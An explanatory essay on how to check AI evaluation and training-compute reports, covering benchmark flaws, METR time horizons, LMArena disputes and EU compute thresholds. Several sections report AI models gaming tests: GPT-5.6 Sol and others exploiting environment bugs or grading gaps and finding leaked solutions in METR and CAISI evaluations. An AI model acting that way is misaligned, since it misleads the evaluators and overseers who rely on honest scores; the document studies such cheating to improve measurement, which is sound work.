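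The answer format can make a larger difference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* describes this for the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests whether models can solve problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI reported 59% for both its o3 model and the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer, while SecureBio's version requires them to identify all the correct answers. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

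Both pairs of scores could be correct, but they lead to different conclusions about progress. OpenAI's scores show no improvement from o1 to o3, while SecureBio's show an improvement of nine points. OpenAI's easier answer format may have been unable to separate the two models. OpenAI disclosed its format but could not have compared it with SecureBio's recommended method, which SecureBio published only after the o3 report.

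Different evaluation harnesses, the software used to run tests, can also produce different scores. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes how researchers at Hugging Face noticed conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After a long investigation, they concluded that the testers had used different harnesses. According to IBM Research, scores from nominally identical evaluations often differ by as much as 20 percentage points.

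Even the unit may differ. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a lower value is better. IBM Research found that testers report it per token, per word or per byte. To convert it from tokens to words, one raises it to the power of the average number of tokens per word:

perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(tokens per word)

If a model has a perplexity of 10 per token on a text with 1.3 tokens per word, its perplexity per word is 10^1.3, or about 20. With four bytes per token, its perplexity per byte is 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. All three values describe the same predictions, but a reader who did not know the units might think they came from three very different models.

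### Machine-readable records

Software can make many of these comparisons if testers record their results in a common format. Every Eval Ever, a project by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and other institutions, provides such a format and a public database.

| Block | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, and how | Whether the tester is the developer, a third party or both together |
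| Model | Which model the tester used, and how they accessed it | A hosted service or the tester's own computers |
| Configuration | The settings for generating answers | Temperature (how random the answers are), maximum output length, prompt template |
| Results | The score and how to interpret it | The metric and the type of score |

Testers can add the model's answer to each question, which lets others recalculate the score. They can also leave fields blank, because the project did not want to lose incomplete but useful results, and the software can at least flag what is missing. Contributors cannot delete or quietly overwrite a record. If two results conflict, as with LLaMA, the database keeps both.

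The project's researchers also tested whether records in this format can be used to check reported scores. They reran models on tasks from HELM, a public leaderboard, and converted both the new and the published scores to the common format. Most of the scores matched, and the researchers traced the rest to faults in the procedure.

Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues introduced in June 2026, builds on these records. It first has to work out which results belong together, because one source may write "gpt-4" and another "OpenAI GPT-4". It then places each score in a hierarchy of benchmark family, composite index, benchmark, subset and metric. A score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH", for instance, turns out to be its accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500. The software then calculates four signals:

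- Reproducibility: whether the record includes the minimum settings for repeating the test. These are the temperature and the maximum output length, with additional items for AI agents.
- Completeness: how much of the wider documentation exists for the benchmark, including its purpose and known limitations.
- Provenance: whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and whether more than one party did.
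- Comparability: whether scores for the same test differ by more than 5%, and which settings differ between them.

The comparability signal does not account for sampling error, so chance alone can trigger it. The provenance signal relies on testers to describe their own relationship to the developer. None of the signals can establish that a score is true; a developer could complete every field and still enter a fabricated score.

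Most records contain too little detail for such comparisons. Among the scores that Reuel and colleagues examined, 95.6% were reported without the maximum output length and 93.9% without the temperature. No score from tests of AI agents came with the agent's plan or its limits. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the wider documentation.

Most pairings of a model with a benchmark had only one source, so readers could compare sources for only about 900 of the 49,865 pairings. Scores from different parties diverged by more than the threshold in 7.2% of these. In a narrower set of 181 groups of scores from several organisations, 94 groups (51.9%) diverged by more than the threshold. This higher share comes from a small number of groups and does not mean that half of all published scores would fail an outside check.

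The project's website now gives lower rates than the paper. According to Reuel and colleagues, the collection has grown to 134,652 distinct scores, 78% of which lack at least one setting, compared with 96.5% in the paper. They also report that 21% of comparisons between parties diverge. These lower rates do not show that developers have started to disclose more, because the new records may come from sources that always disclosed more.

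### What developers leave out

The STREAM standard for reports on chemical and biological tests addresses the same problem with a checklist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied it to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, and the three authors settled disagreements together and invited the companies to comment.

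The paper gives the number of criteria as 23 in one place and 28 in another, apparently because some of the 28 entries in the checklist are alternatives. Three apply only if people graded the answers, and three others only if a model did. Three more apply only if the developer compared the model with humans, and two only if it did not. At most 23 can therefore apply to a single test.

At least one of the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, and 8 of them in full. No single report came close to that for any one test:

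| Report | Most criteria met for one test, at least in part |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or specified what result would have disproved the conclusions.

The reports also omitted different information. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the analysts added published scores from human experts, they found that the model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison was imperfect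 because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

These three reports were among the most detailed available at the time, and all were published before STREAM. The results therefore don't measure how developers report today or how less forthcoming companies reported then.

### Checking with a language model

Language models can do part of the tedious work of looking up every figure in a long report. The reader who questioned the Mythos Preview charts also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for problems in them, and it flagged the "Dishonesty rate" chart first.

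*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on published AI papers. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search each paper for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. GPT-5 then rechecked the list to remove false alarms and mark mistakes that could affect the results or mislead readers. The researchers told it to ignore matters of opinion, such as a paper's originality.

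The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers from two leading machine learning conferences and a journal, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Just over half of the flags concerned mathematics, 9.3% concerned tables or figures, and 5.3% concerned references to the wrong equation, table or figure. The average for NeurIPS, one of the conferences, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

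Some flags came from useful cross-reference checks. One robotics paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. In another paper, the checker flagged that a data set of about 0.3 million sentence pairs was reported as having 30 million. The correct size was not in the paper and the checker had no search tool, so the figure must have come from its training.

The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers where the checker had flagged at least one serious mistake, and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60.0% of the planted mistakes on average. If both rates applied to all 2,500 papers, an average paper would have about 6.5 genuine mistakes, of which the checker would have flagged about 3.9.

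That estimate is rough because the researchers judged their own system's flags, the 60 papers were not typical of the whole sample, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than real ones. The checker rated 76 of the confirmed mistakes as serious and the researchers rated 86 as serious, but they agreed on only 62.

Many false alarms came from the software that converted the papers into text. In one case, it lost a square root sign, so a correct formula looked wrong. In another, it lost the indentation that showed how an algorithm's steps were grouped. Unusual notation also misled the checker. Bianchi and colleagues found that conversion errors were fairly easy to recognise from the checker's explanations, but a person still had to read them.

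The checker costs less than $0.50 per paper, so the main burden is the time a reader spends reviewing its flags. At ten minutes per flag, the 316 flags would take almost 53 hours, including nearly nine hours on the 53 false alarms. The proportion of false alarms would probably be higher in a carefully edited report. At the rates above, the checker raises about 0.8 false alarms per paper. If it did the same for a report with a single real mistake, which it would find 60% of the time, more than half of its flags would be wrong. A reader who published the flags without checking them could wrongly accuse a developer of errors.

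According to the abstract of the paper by Bianchi and colleagues, the checker can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identifies, but the figures in the body give 65.4%. The researchers looked at 240 confirmed mistakes. The checker proposed fixes for 207 of them, and 157 of those fixes were correct. The 75.8% is therefore the share of proposed fixes that were correct (157 of 207), while the share of mistakes that the checker correctly fixed is 65.4% (157 of 240).

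## What a consistent report can still get wrong

A reader who finds no contradictions in a report may conclude that the report is right. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The figures in the report agree with one another.
2. If one of them were wrong, it would disagree with another.
3. The test measures the ability that the report describes.
4. The report leaves out nothing that would change the reader's view of the model.
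5. So the report gives a true picture of the model.

Arithmetic and cross-reference checks can establish that the figures agree, but each of the other premises can fail.

Figures can agree with each other and still be wrong if they share a source, such as a mistyped table. A test does not measure the stated ability if its questions or grader are flawed, or if the model cheats. A developer who publishes only the best of five runs leaves out the other four results, which readers need.

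### What a trial balance misses

Bookkeepers have long had the same problem. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction twice, once as a debit and once as a credit. A trial balance lists the balances of all the accounts on a given date, and its debit and credit columns must have the same total. A difference between the totals means there is a mistake, but several kinds of mistake leave the totals equal, and four of these have close counterparts in evaluation reports.

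| Error | In the accounts | In an evaluation report |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody records a sale, so it is missing from both columns | The developer runs a test five times and reports one run |
| Wrong original entry | A clerk misreads an invoice for £540 and enters £450 on both sides | The grader marks a correct answer wrong, and the software calculates every total from that verdict |
| Compensating errors | One debit is £100 too high, and so is an unrelated credit | The grader fails ten right answers and passes ten wrong ones |
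| Wrong classification | A clerk records a repair bill as the purchase of a machine | The developer lists one model's score under another model's name |

Grading errors that cancel out in the total can still do harm. Suppose the chemistry test has 100 organic and 100 inorganic questions, and the model answers 60 of each correctly. If the grader fails ten right answers in organic chemistry and passes ten wrong ones in inorganic chemistry, the total is still 120, but the report shows scores of 50% and 70% instead of 60% and 60%. A customer who needs a model for inorganic chemistry would overestimate this one.

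### Flawed test questions

Wrong original entries often come from a flawed question or grader. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark question with the correct answer "$5", where the grader rejected "$5.00" and "5 dollars". To find such questions, Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong use statistics to identify those that unusually many models get wrong, and a language model then helps select some for human review. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions they flagged had demonstrable flaws. After one benchmark was corrected, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

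OpenAI found flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. In each task, a model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then decide whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found that at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

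In 49 of these tasks, the tests required a specific implementation that the description did not mention. For instance, one set of tests called a new function by name, so a correct repair that used a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description had not asked for. The remaining 7 had other faults.

A score on this benchmark can be calculated correctly and still understate a model's ability. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, and a reader might attribute the missing 16.4 points to the model's limitations. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

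The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. This selection was also more likely to find overly strict tests than overly lenient ones. A lenient test lets models pass, so its task would be less likely to be in the sample.

OpenAI also found evidence that some tasks were in the models' training data, which raises scores. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that its information about the parameter came from the software's release notes. Strict tests lower the score and memorised solutions raise it, and the percentage alone does not show which effect is larger.

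OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks in one review, and software engineers counted 249 in a separate review.

Some of these tests reject correct solutions, while others accept incomplete ones, so their errors can partly cancel out. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with this score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, as the engineers counted, the minimum is 105. The model may have passed them by guessing requirements missing from the description, reproducing a memorized solution or benefiting from a weak test.

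### A mistake between the results and the headline

The research organisation METR summarises a model's results as a time horizon. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled human two hours. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

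METR (2026) explains how it calculates this figure. It gives a model about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that a human completes in time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The software should choose the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely.

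Until March 3, 2026, the software also penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Strong models pass most of the tasks in the collection, so the shallow curves overestimated the task length at which these models' success rate falls to 50%. The correction cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Checking the published figures against one another could not have revealed this mistake. The penalty did not affect the recorded passes and failures, and a graph and a table based on the same curve would have agreed. Someone had to read the code or refit the curve to the raw data to find it. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the code and the data, and lists the correction among its updates.

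Even a correct calculation depends on choices that can change the result considerably. METR tried several alternative choices for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at that point.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Same method, with every task under 15 minutes changed to a success | about 9 h |
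| Adjusted for errors in the estimated length of tasks | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in length | 5 h 20 min |

The nine-hour figure is the strangest because changing some failures to successes shortened the time horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallow. With those counted as successes, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

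METR does not regard the lower figures as corrections. It warns that the adjustment for task length is especially uncertain, and reasonable alternatives generally stay within its wide confidence intervals. It considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis method. Two months earlier, one of the original time horizon study's main authors wrote in METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

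### Three time horizons for one model

The result can depend even more on how testers count cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It calculated the model's time horizon under three rules for counting cheating.

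| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three successes by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester leaves out the cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so the rule for counting cheating determines whether this task suggests a longer or a shorter horizon.

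Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR without any data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than a year. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

A report that gave only one of these figures could be consistent. All three also depend on METR detecting the cheating, because an undetected case counts as an ordinary success under every rule. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual review to flag suspicious attempts, and several people check the flagged attempts before changing any scores.

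### Cheating in a government centre's logs

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating, and Hamin and Edelman reported the results in late 2025. Cybench and CVE-Bench test cybersecurity skills.

| Benchmark | How the model cheated | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
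| Cybench | Found information that revealed the solution | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Found information that revealed the solution | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Exploited a gap in the grading | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploited a gap in the grading | 4.8% |

Hamin and Edelman describe these rates as lower bounds. CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so it used language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that three models examined each log and rated, from 1 to 10, their confidence in any cheating they found. The rates include only cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

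The same amount of cheating distorts a low score proportionally more than a high one. If a model succeeds in 60% of attempts and 4.8 percentage points of that come from cheating, 8% of its successes are false. If it succeeds in only 10% of attempts, the same 4.8 points make up almost half of its successes. The published rates combine CAISI's past evaluations, so a particular model's rate could be much higher or lower.

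The review also showed that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other testers had been running it without. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI learned this from the other testers' published logs, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly state which setting to use. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline.

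### Llama 4 on LMArena

Three disputes from spring 2025 were about real scores that critics considered misleading. Newer models have since replaced the ones involved.

Visitors to the website LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, enter a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that an entry for Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick ranked second in April 2025, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entry differed from the model that Meta had released to the public. Meta disclosed in fine print that it had used an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation, according to an article from The Verge reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

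An experimental version of Meta's Maverick model ranked second on LMArena. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The second-place result was correct for the experimental version, but anyone who attributed it to the released model was confusing the two versions.

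LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review and announced changes to its policy. Meta replied that it experiments with "all types of custom variants". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included "Experimental". Whether this was selective reporting, as defined earlier, depends on whether Meta meant readers to take the ranking as the released model's, which is unclear from its public replies.

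### The best of 27 entries

A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) criticised LMArena's practice of letting developers test models privately before release. The paper counted 27 private entries from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out. A developer could compare its private entries' scores, release the best model and leave the other scores unpublished.

Submitting several models to LMArena and reporting only the highest score creates the same bias as reporting the best of five runs, because each score depends on a limited number of votes. If a developer submits 27 identical models and each score has a margin of error of ±21 points, the highest score will on average be about 21 points too high.

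Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers disclose in the paper that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the criticism. LMArena says that in March 2024 it published its policy on testing unreleased models, and that any developer may submit several versions, as capacity allows. It points out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference in their scores was within the expected noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the higher score still benefits from the noise.

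The two sides also disagree about the size of the bias. The paper says in one place that a simulation with 10 private versions raised the best score by about 100 points, and in another that 20 versions raised it by about 50. These figures cannot both come from the same simulation, since the expected highest score increases with the number of entries. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed models vary, and that they chose this amount arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

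LMArena adds that the bias fades as new visitors vote. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. If all 3,000 earlier votes came before the developer chose the winner, and the score behaves roughly like an average of votes, 2,000 new votes would only reduce the bias from 11 points to about 7.

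LMArena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases. Willison objected that this leaves the main problem in place, since the developer can still use the scores to choose which model to release. In a reply quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers satisfy users' preferences. Private testing can help a developer find a better model, but the chosen model's higher score may be partly due to luck.

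### OpenAI's announced score for o3

The third dispute concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company's new o3 model could score over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a great deal of computation to answer. Other available models scored less than 2%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own results on April 18, 2025, after OpenAI had released o3, and had measured a score of about 10%.

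A TechCrunch article reposted by BusinessGhana concludes that OpenAI's higher score for o3 was probably an upper bound from a version that used more computing power than the released one, and notes that OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested that differences in software, computation or the set of problems could explain the gap. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that OpenAI attributed the gap to the released model being "tuned for speed".

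Both figures may therefore be correct. The announcement was misleading for a customer who expected the released model to score 25%, but deliberate misreporting is hard to establish because OpenAI had disclosed the heavy use of computation and published the lower score.

Readers in December also lacked information about the test itself. OpenAI had sponsored FrontierMath, and Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI announced the partnership around the time of the o3 announcement but did not then clarify who owned the problems and who had access to them. Readers needed this information to judge how independent the test was, though its omission does not show that the score was wrong.

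### When falsified reports pass

Because consistency checks catch slips more easily than falsification, passing one can make it slightly more likely that a report is falsified.

Suppose that 2% of reports are falsified, another 20% contain slips and the rest are sound. A check flags 10% of the falsified reports, 60% of those with slips and none of the sound ones. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how often developers falsify evaluation reports. For 10,000 reports, the results would be:

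| Type of report | Number | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Containing slips | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Sound | 7,800 | 0 | 7,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,220 | 8,780 |

Of the 1,220 flagged reports, 20 (1.6%) are falsified, compared with 180 (2.05%) of the 8,780 that passed. Before the check, every report had a 2% probability of being falsified. A flag therefore slightly lowers the probability that a report is falsified, because slips cause almost all the flags.

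The check is still useful for finding slips. The share of reports with slips falls from 20% before the check to 9.1% among those that pass, and the share of sound reports rises from 78% to 88.8%.

The result for falsification depends on the assumptions. A flag makes falsification more likely only if the check flags falsified reports more often than honest ones. In the example, it flags 10% of falsified reports and 12.2% of honest ones, counting those with slips as honest. Changing one assumption at a time gives different results:

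| Assumption | Falsified among flagged reports | Falsified among passed reports |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.64% | 2.05% |
| The check flags 30% of falsified reports | 4.76% | 1.60% |
| Only 5% of reports contain slips | 6.25% | 1.86% |
| The check also flags 5% of sound reports | 1.24% | 2.15% |

A flag is therefore more suspicious in a carefully edited report, where slips are rare. Even then, about 94% of flagged reports in the example are honest, so the reader should ask for an explanation before accusing anyone.

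Defenders of routine checks can reply that the example ignores how the checks affect developers' behaviour. A developer who wants to inflate a score on 200 questions from 60% to 66% has to add 12 correct answers to the total, spread them across the categories and recalculate the rates and intervals, which is easy with software. If the developer must also hand over the logs, someone has to change 12 verdicts and invent 12 plausible answers to match. Each further record adds work and another chance of a mistake.

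Developers can also learn to evade a check by running it themselves before they publish. If they all do this and the check no longer flags any falsified reports, 2.27% of the reports that pass in the original example would be falsified. But if the extra effort persuades half of the would-be falsifiers to report honestly and without slips, the share falls to 1.14%.

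## Counting training compute in two ways

A compute figure is easier to check than a test score in one respect, because there are two ways to calculate it. One method uses the chips and how long they ran, and the other uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. If a developer publishes the inputs to both, a reader can calculate the total both ways and compare the results.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover both methods. The guidelines are not binding, but they explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act when enforcing it.

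### The two formulas

The hardware method is the formula from the first section, with the number of chips and their running time as separate terms:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

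The architecture method needs no information about the chips. For many large language models, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the software works out how to adjust the parameters to reduce the model's error. This takes about four operations per parameter, two to calculate how the parameter should change and two to pass the error signal back to earlier layers. Erben and colleagues note that a frozen parameter, which training leaves unchanged, takes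 only four operations in total because the software can skip the two that calculate its change.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues count only these active parameters in P. If a model has 600 billion parameters and 40 billion are active, using the total would make the result 15 times too high.

The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the text, which takes more compute per token in longer texts. A footnote in the guidelines says this omission is negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Almost every language model meets this condition as written, because one twelfth of a 131,000-token input is only about 11,000, and language models have millions or billions of parameters. The drafters probably meant the width of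 the model's layers, which is typically in the thousands, rather than the number of parameters.

### Thresholds and the margin of error

The European Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions, such as a model that can only transcribe speech. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. The Commission says it raised the threshold after deciding that some of its original example models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be.

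The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider must then submit a notification, which under the guidelines should give the compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it. Providers should estimate their compute before the main training run begins and keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold.

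The lower threshold covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, while the higher one covers "cumulative" compute, which also includes compute used for work such as generating training data. The definitions are in paragraph 118, although paragraph 15 cites paragraph 115 for them, probably because the numbering changed during drafting.

Providers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A report of 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore allows for an actual total between 5.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.04 × 10²⁵. A provider could in good faith report any estimate from about 7.7 × 10²⁴ up to the threshold for a model that is above it. In the earlier example of 4,000 chips, raising the utilisation from 48% to 49% took the total across the threshold. Both totals round to 1.0 × 10²⁵ at the two significant figures used in the notification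 format, so the notification would not show whether the model is above the threshold.

It is unclear whether the European Commission has revised the guidelines since publishing them. The Commission's page gives the publication date as 18 July 2025, but a July 2026 update from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives it as 18 July 2026. The later date could refer to a revision, but it may be a mistake, since the day and month are the same.

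The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is in dispute. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ because the current one would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

### The Commission's own examples

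The guidelines illustrate the formulas with eight unnamed models, in enough detail for readers to repeat the calculations. Totals are in units of 10²³ FLOP.

| Model | Inputs | Printed total | Recalculated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 200,000 chip-hours, peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second, 50% utilisation | 1 | 1.08 |
| C | 0.6 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 | 1.30 |
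| D | 1.54 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 | 1.66 |
| E | 1.7 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 | 3.67 |
| F | 2.5 billion parameters, 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| G | 2.6 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 | 1.56 |
| H | 370,000 chip-hours, peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, 50% utilisation | 6.5 | 6.59 |

The totals for D, G and H are slightly too low, apparently because someone truncated them instead of rounding, although the totals for C and E are correctly rounded up. The errors are harmless because they are at most 4%, within the allowed margin of 30%, and all three models are well above 10²³ FLOP either way.

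Model B is a closer case. Its printed total is exactly 10²³, and a model must exceed that figure to meet the criterion. The recalculated total is 8% above the threshold at the 50% utilisation the Commission assumed. It would fall below the threshold if utilisation were under about 46%, so the assumption matters more than the rounding.

### Using one method to check the other

If both formulas describe the same training run, their results should be roughly equal. A reader who knows everything except the utilisation can therefore calculate it:

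U = 6PD / (N × L × H)

Suppose a developer reports training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 1,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 20 days. The architecture method gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the chips could have performed at most 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The implied utilisation is 365%, which is impossible. If someone misplaced a decimal point and the correct number is 1.5 trillion tokens, the utilisation is 36%, within the typical range of 20% to 60%.

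In practice, the two methods rarely give exactly the same estimate. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite an earlier analysis in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs were guesses.

The two counts can differ partly because chips may repeat operations to save memory. If they repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so a count of every operation is a third higher than 6PD.

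Close agreement can also be meaningless. Developers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by the operations per token, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. Substituting this into the hardware formula gives

C = N × L × H × (6P × D/L) / (N × H) = 6PD

The number of chips and the training duration cancel out, so the two totals agree no matter how many tokens the developer reports. The comparison is informative only if at least one input comes from a separate record, such as a cloud provider's invoice for the chip-hours.

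Even with a separate record, the check is poor at catching a small, deliberate understatement. Suppose a run took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, and the developer omits a quarter of the tokens from its report. The declared total falls to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. Combined with the true chip-hours, that total implies 30% utilisation, which is as ordinary as 40%.

### Llama 3.1 405B

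The two counts can be compared for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues use the 6PD formula to put its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. The chip time usually quoted for the model is 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, these chips could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. This implies a utilisation of about 35%, below the 38% to 43% usually quoted from Meta.

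Part of the gap comes from the formula. Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation, which accounts for the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. About 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens, for which attention takes a lot of compute. This total raises the implied utilisation to 37%.

The rest may come from interruptions and other work, which the total chip-hours can include but a utilisation figure, which normally describes chips that are busy training, does not. Erben and colleagues say that Meta used 16,384 chips, so 30.84 million chip-hours correspond to about 78 days.

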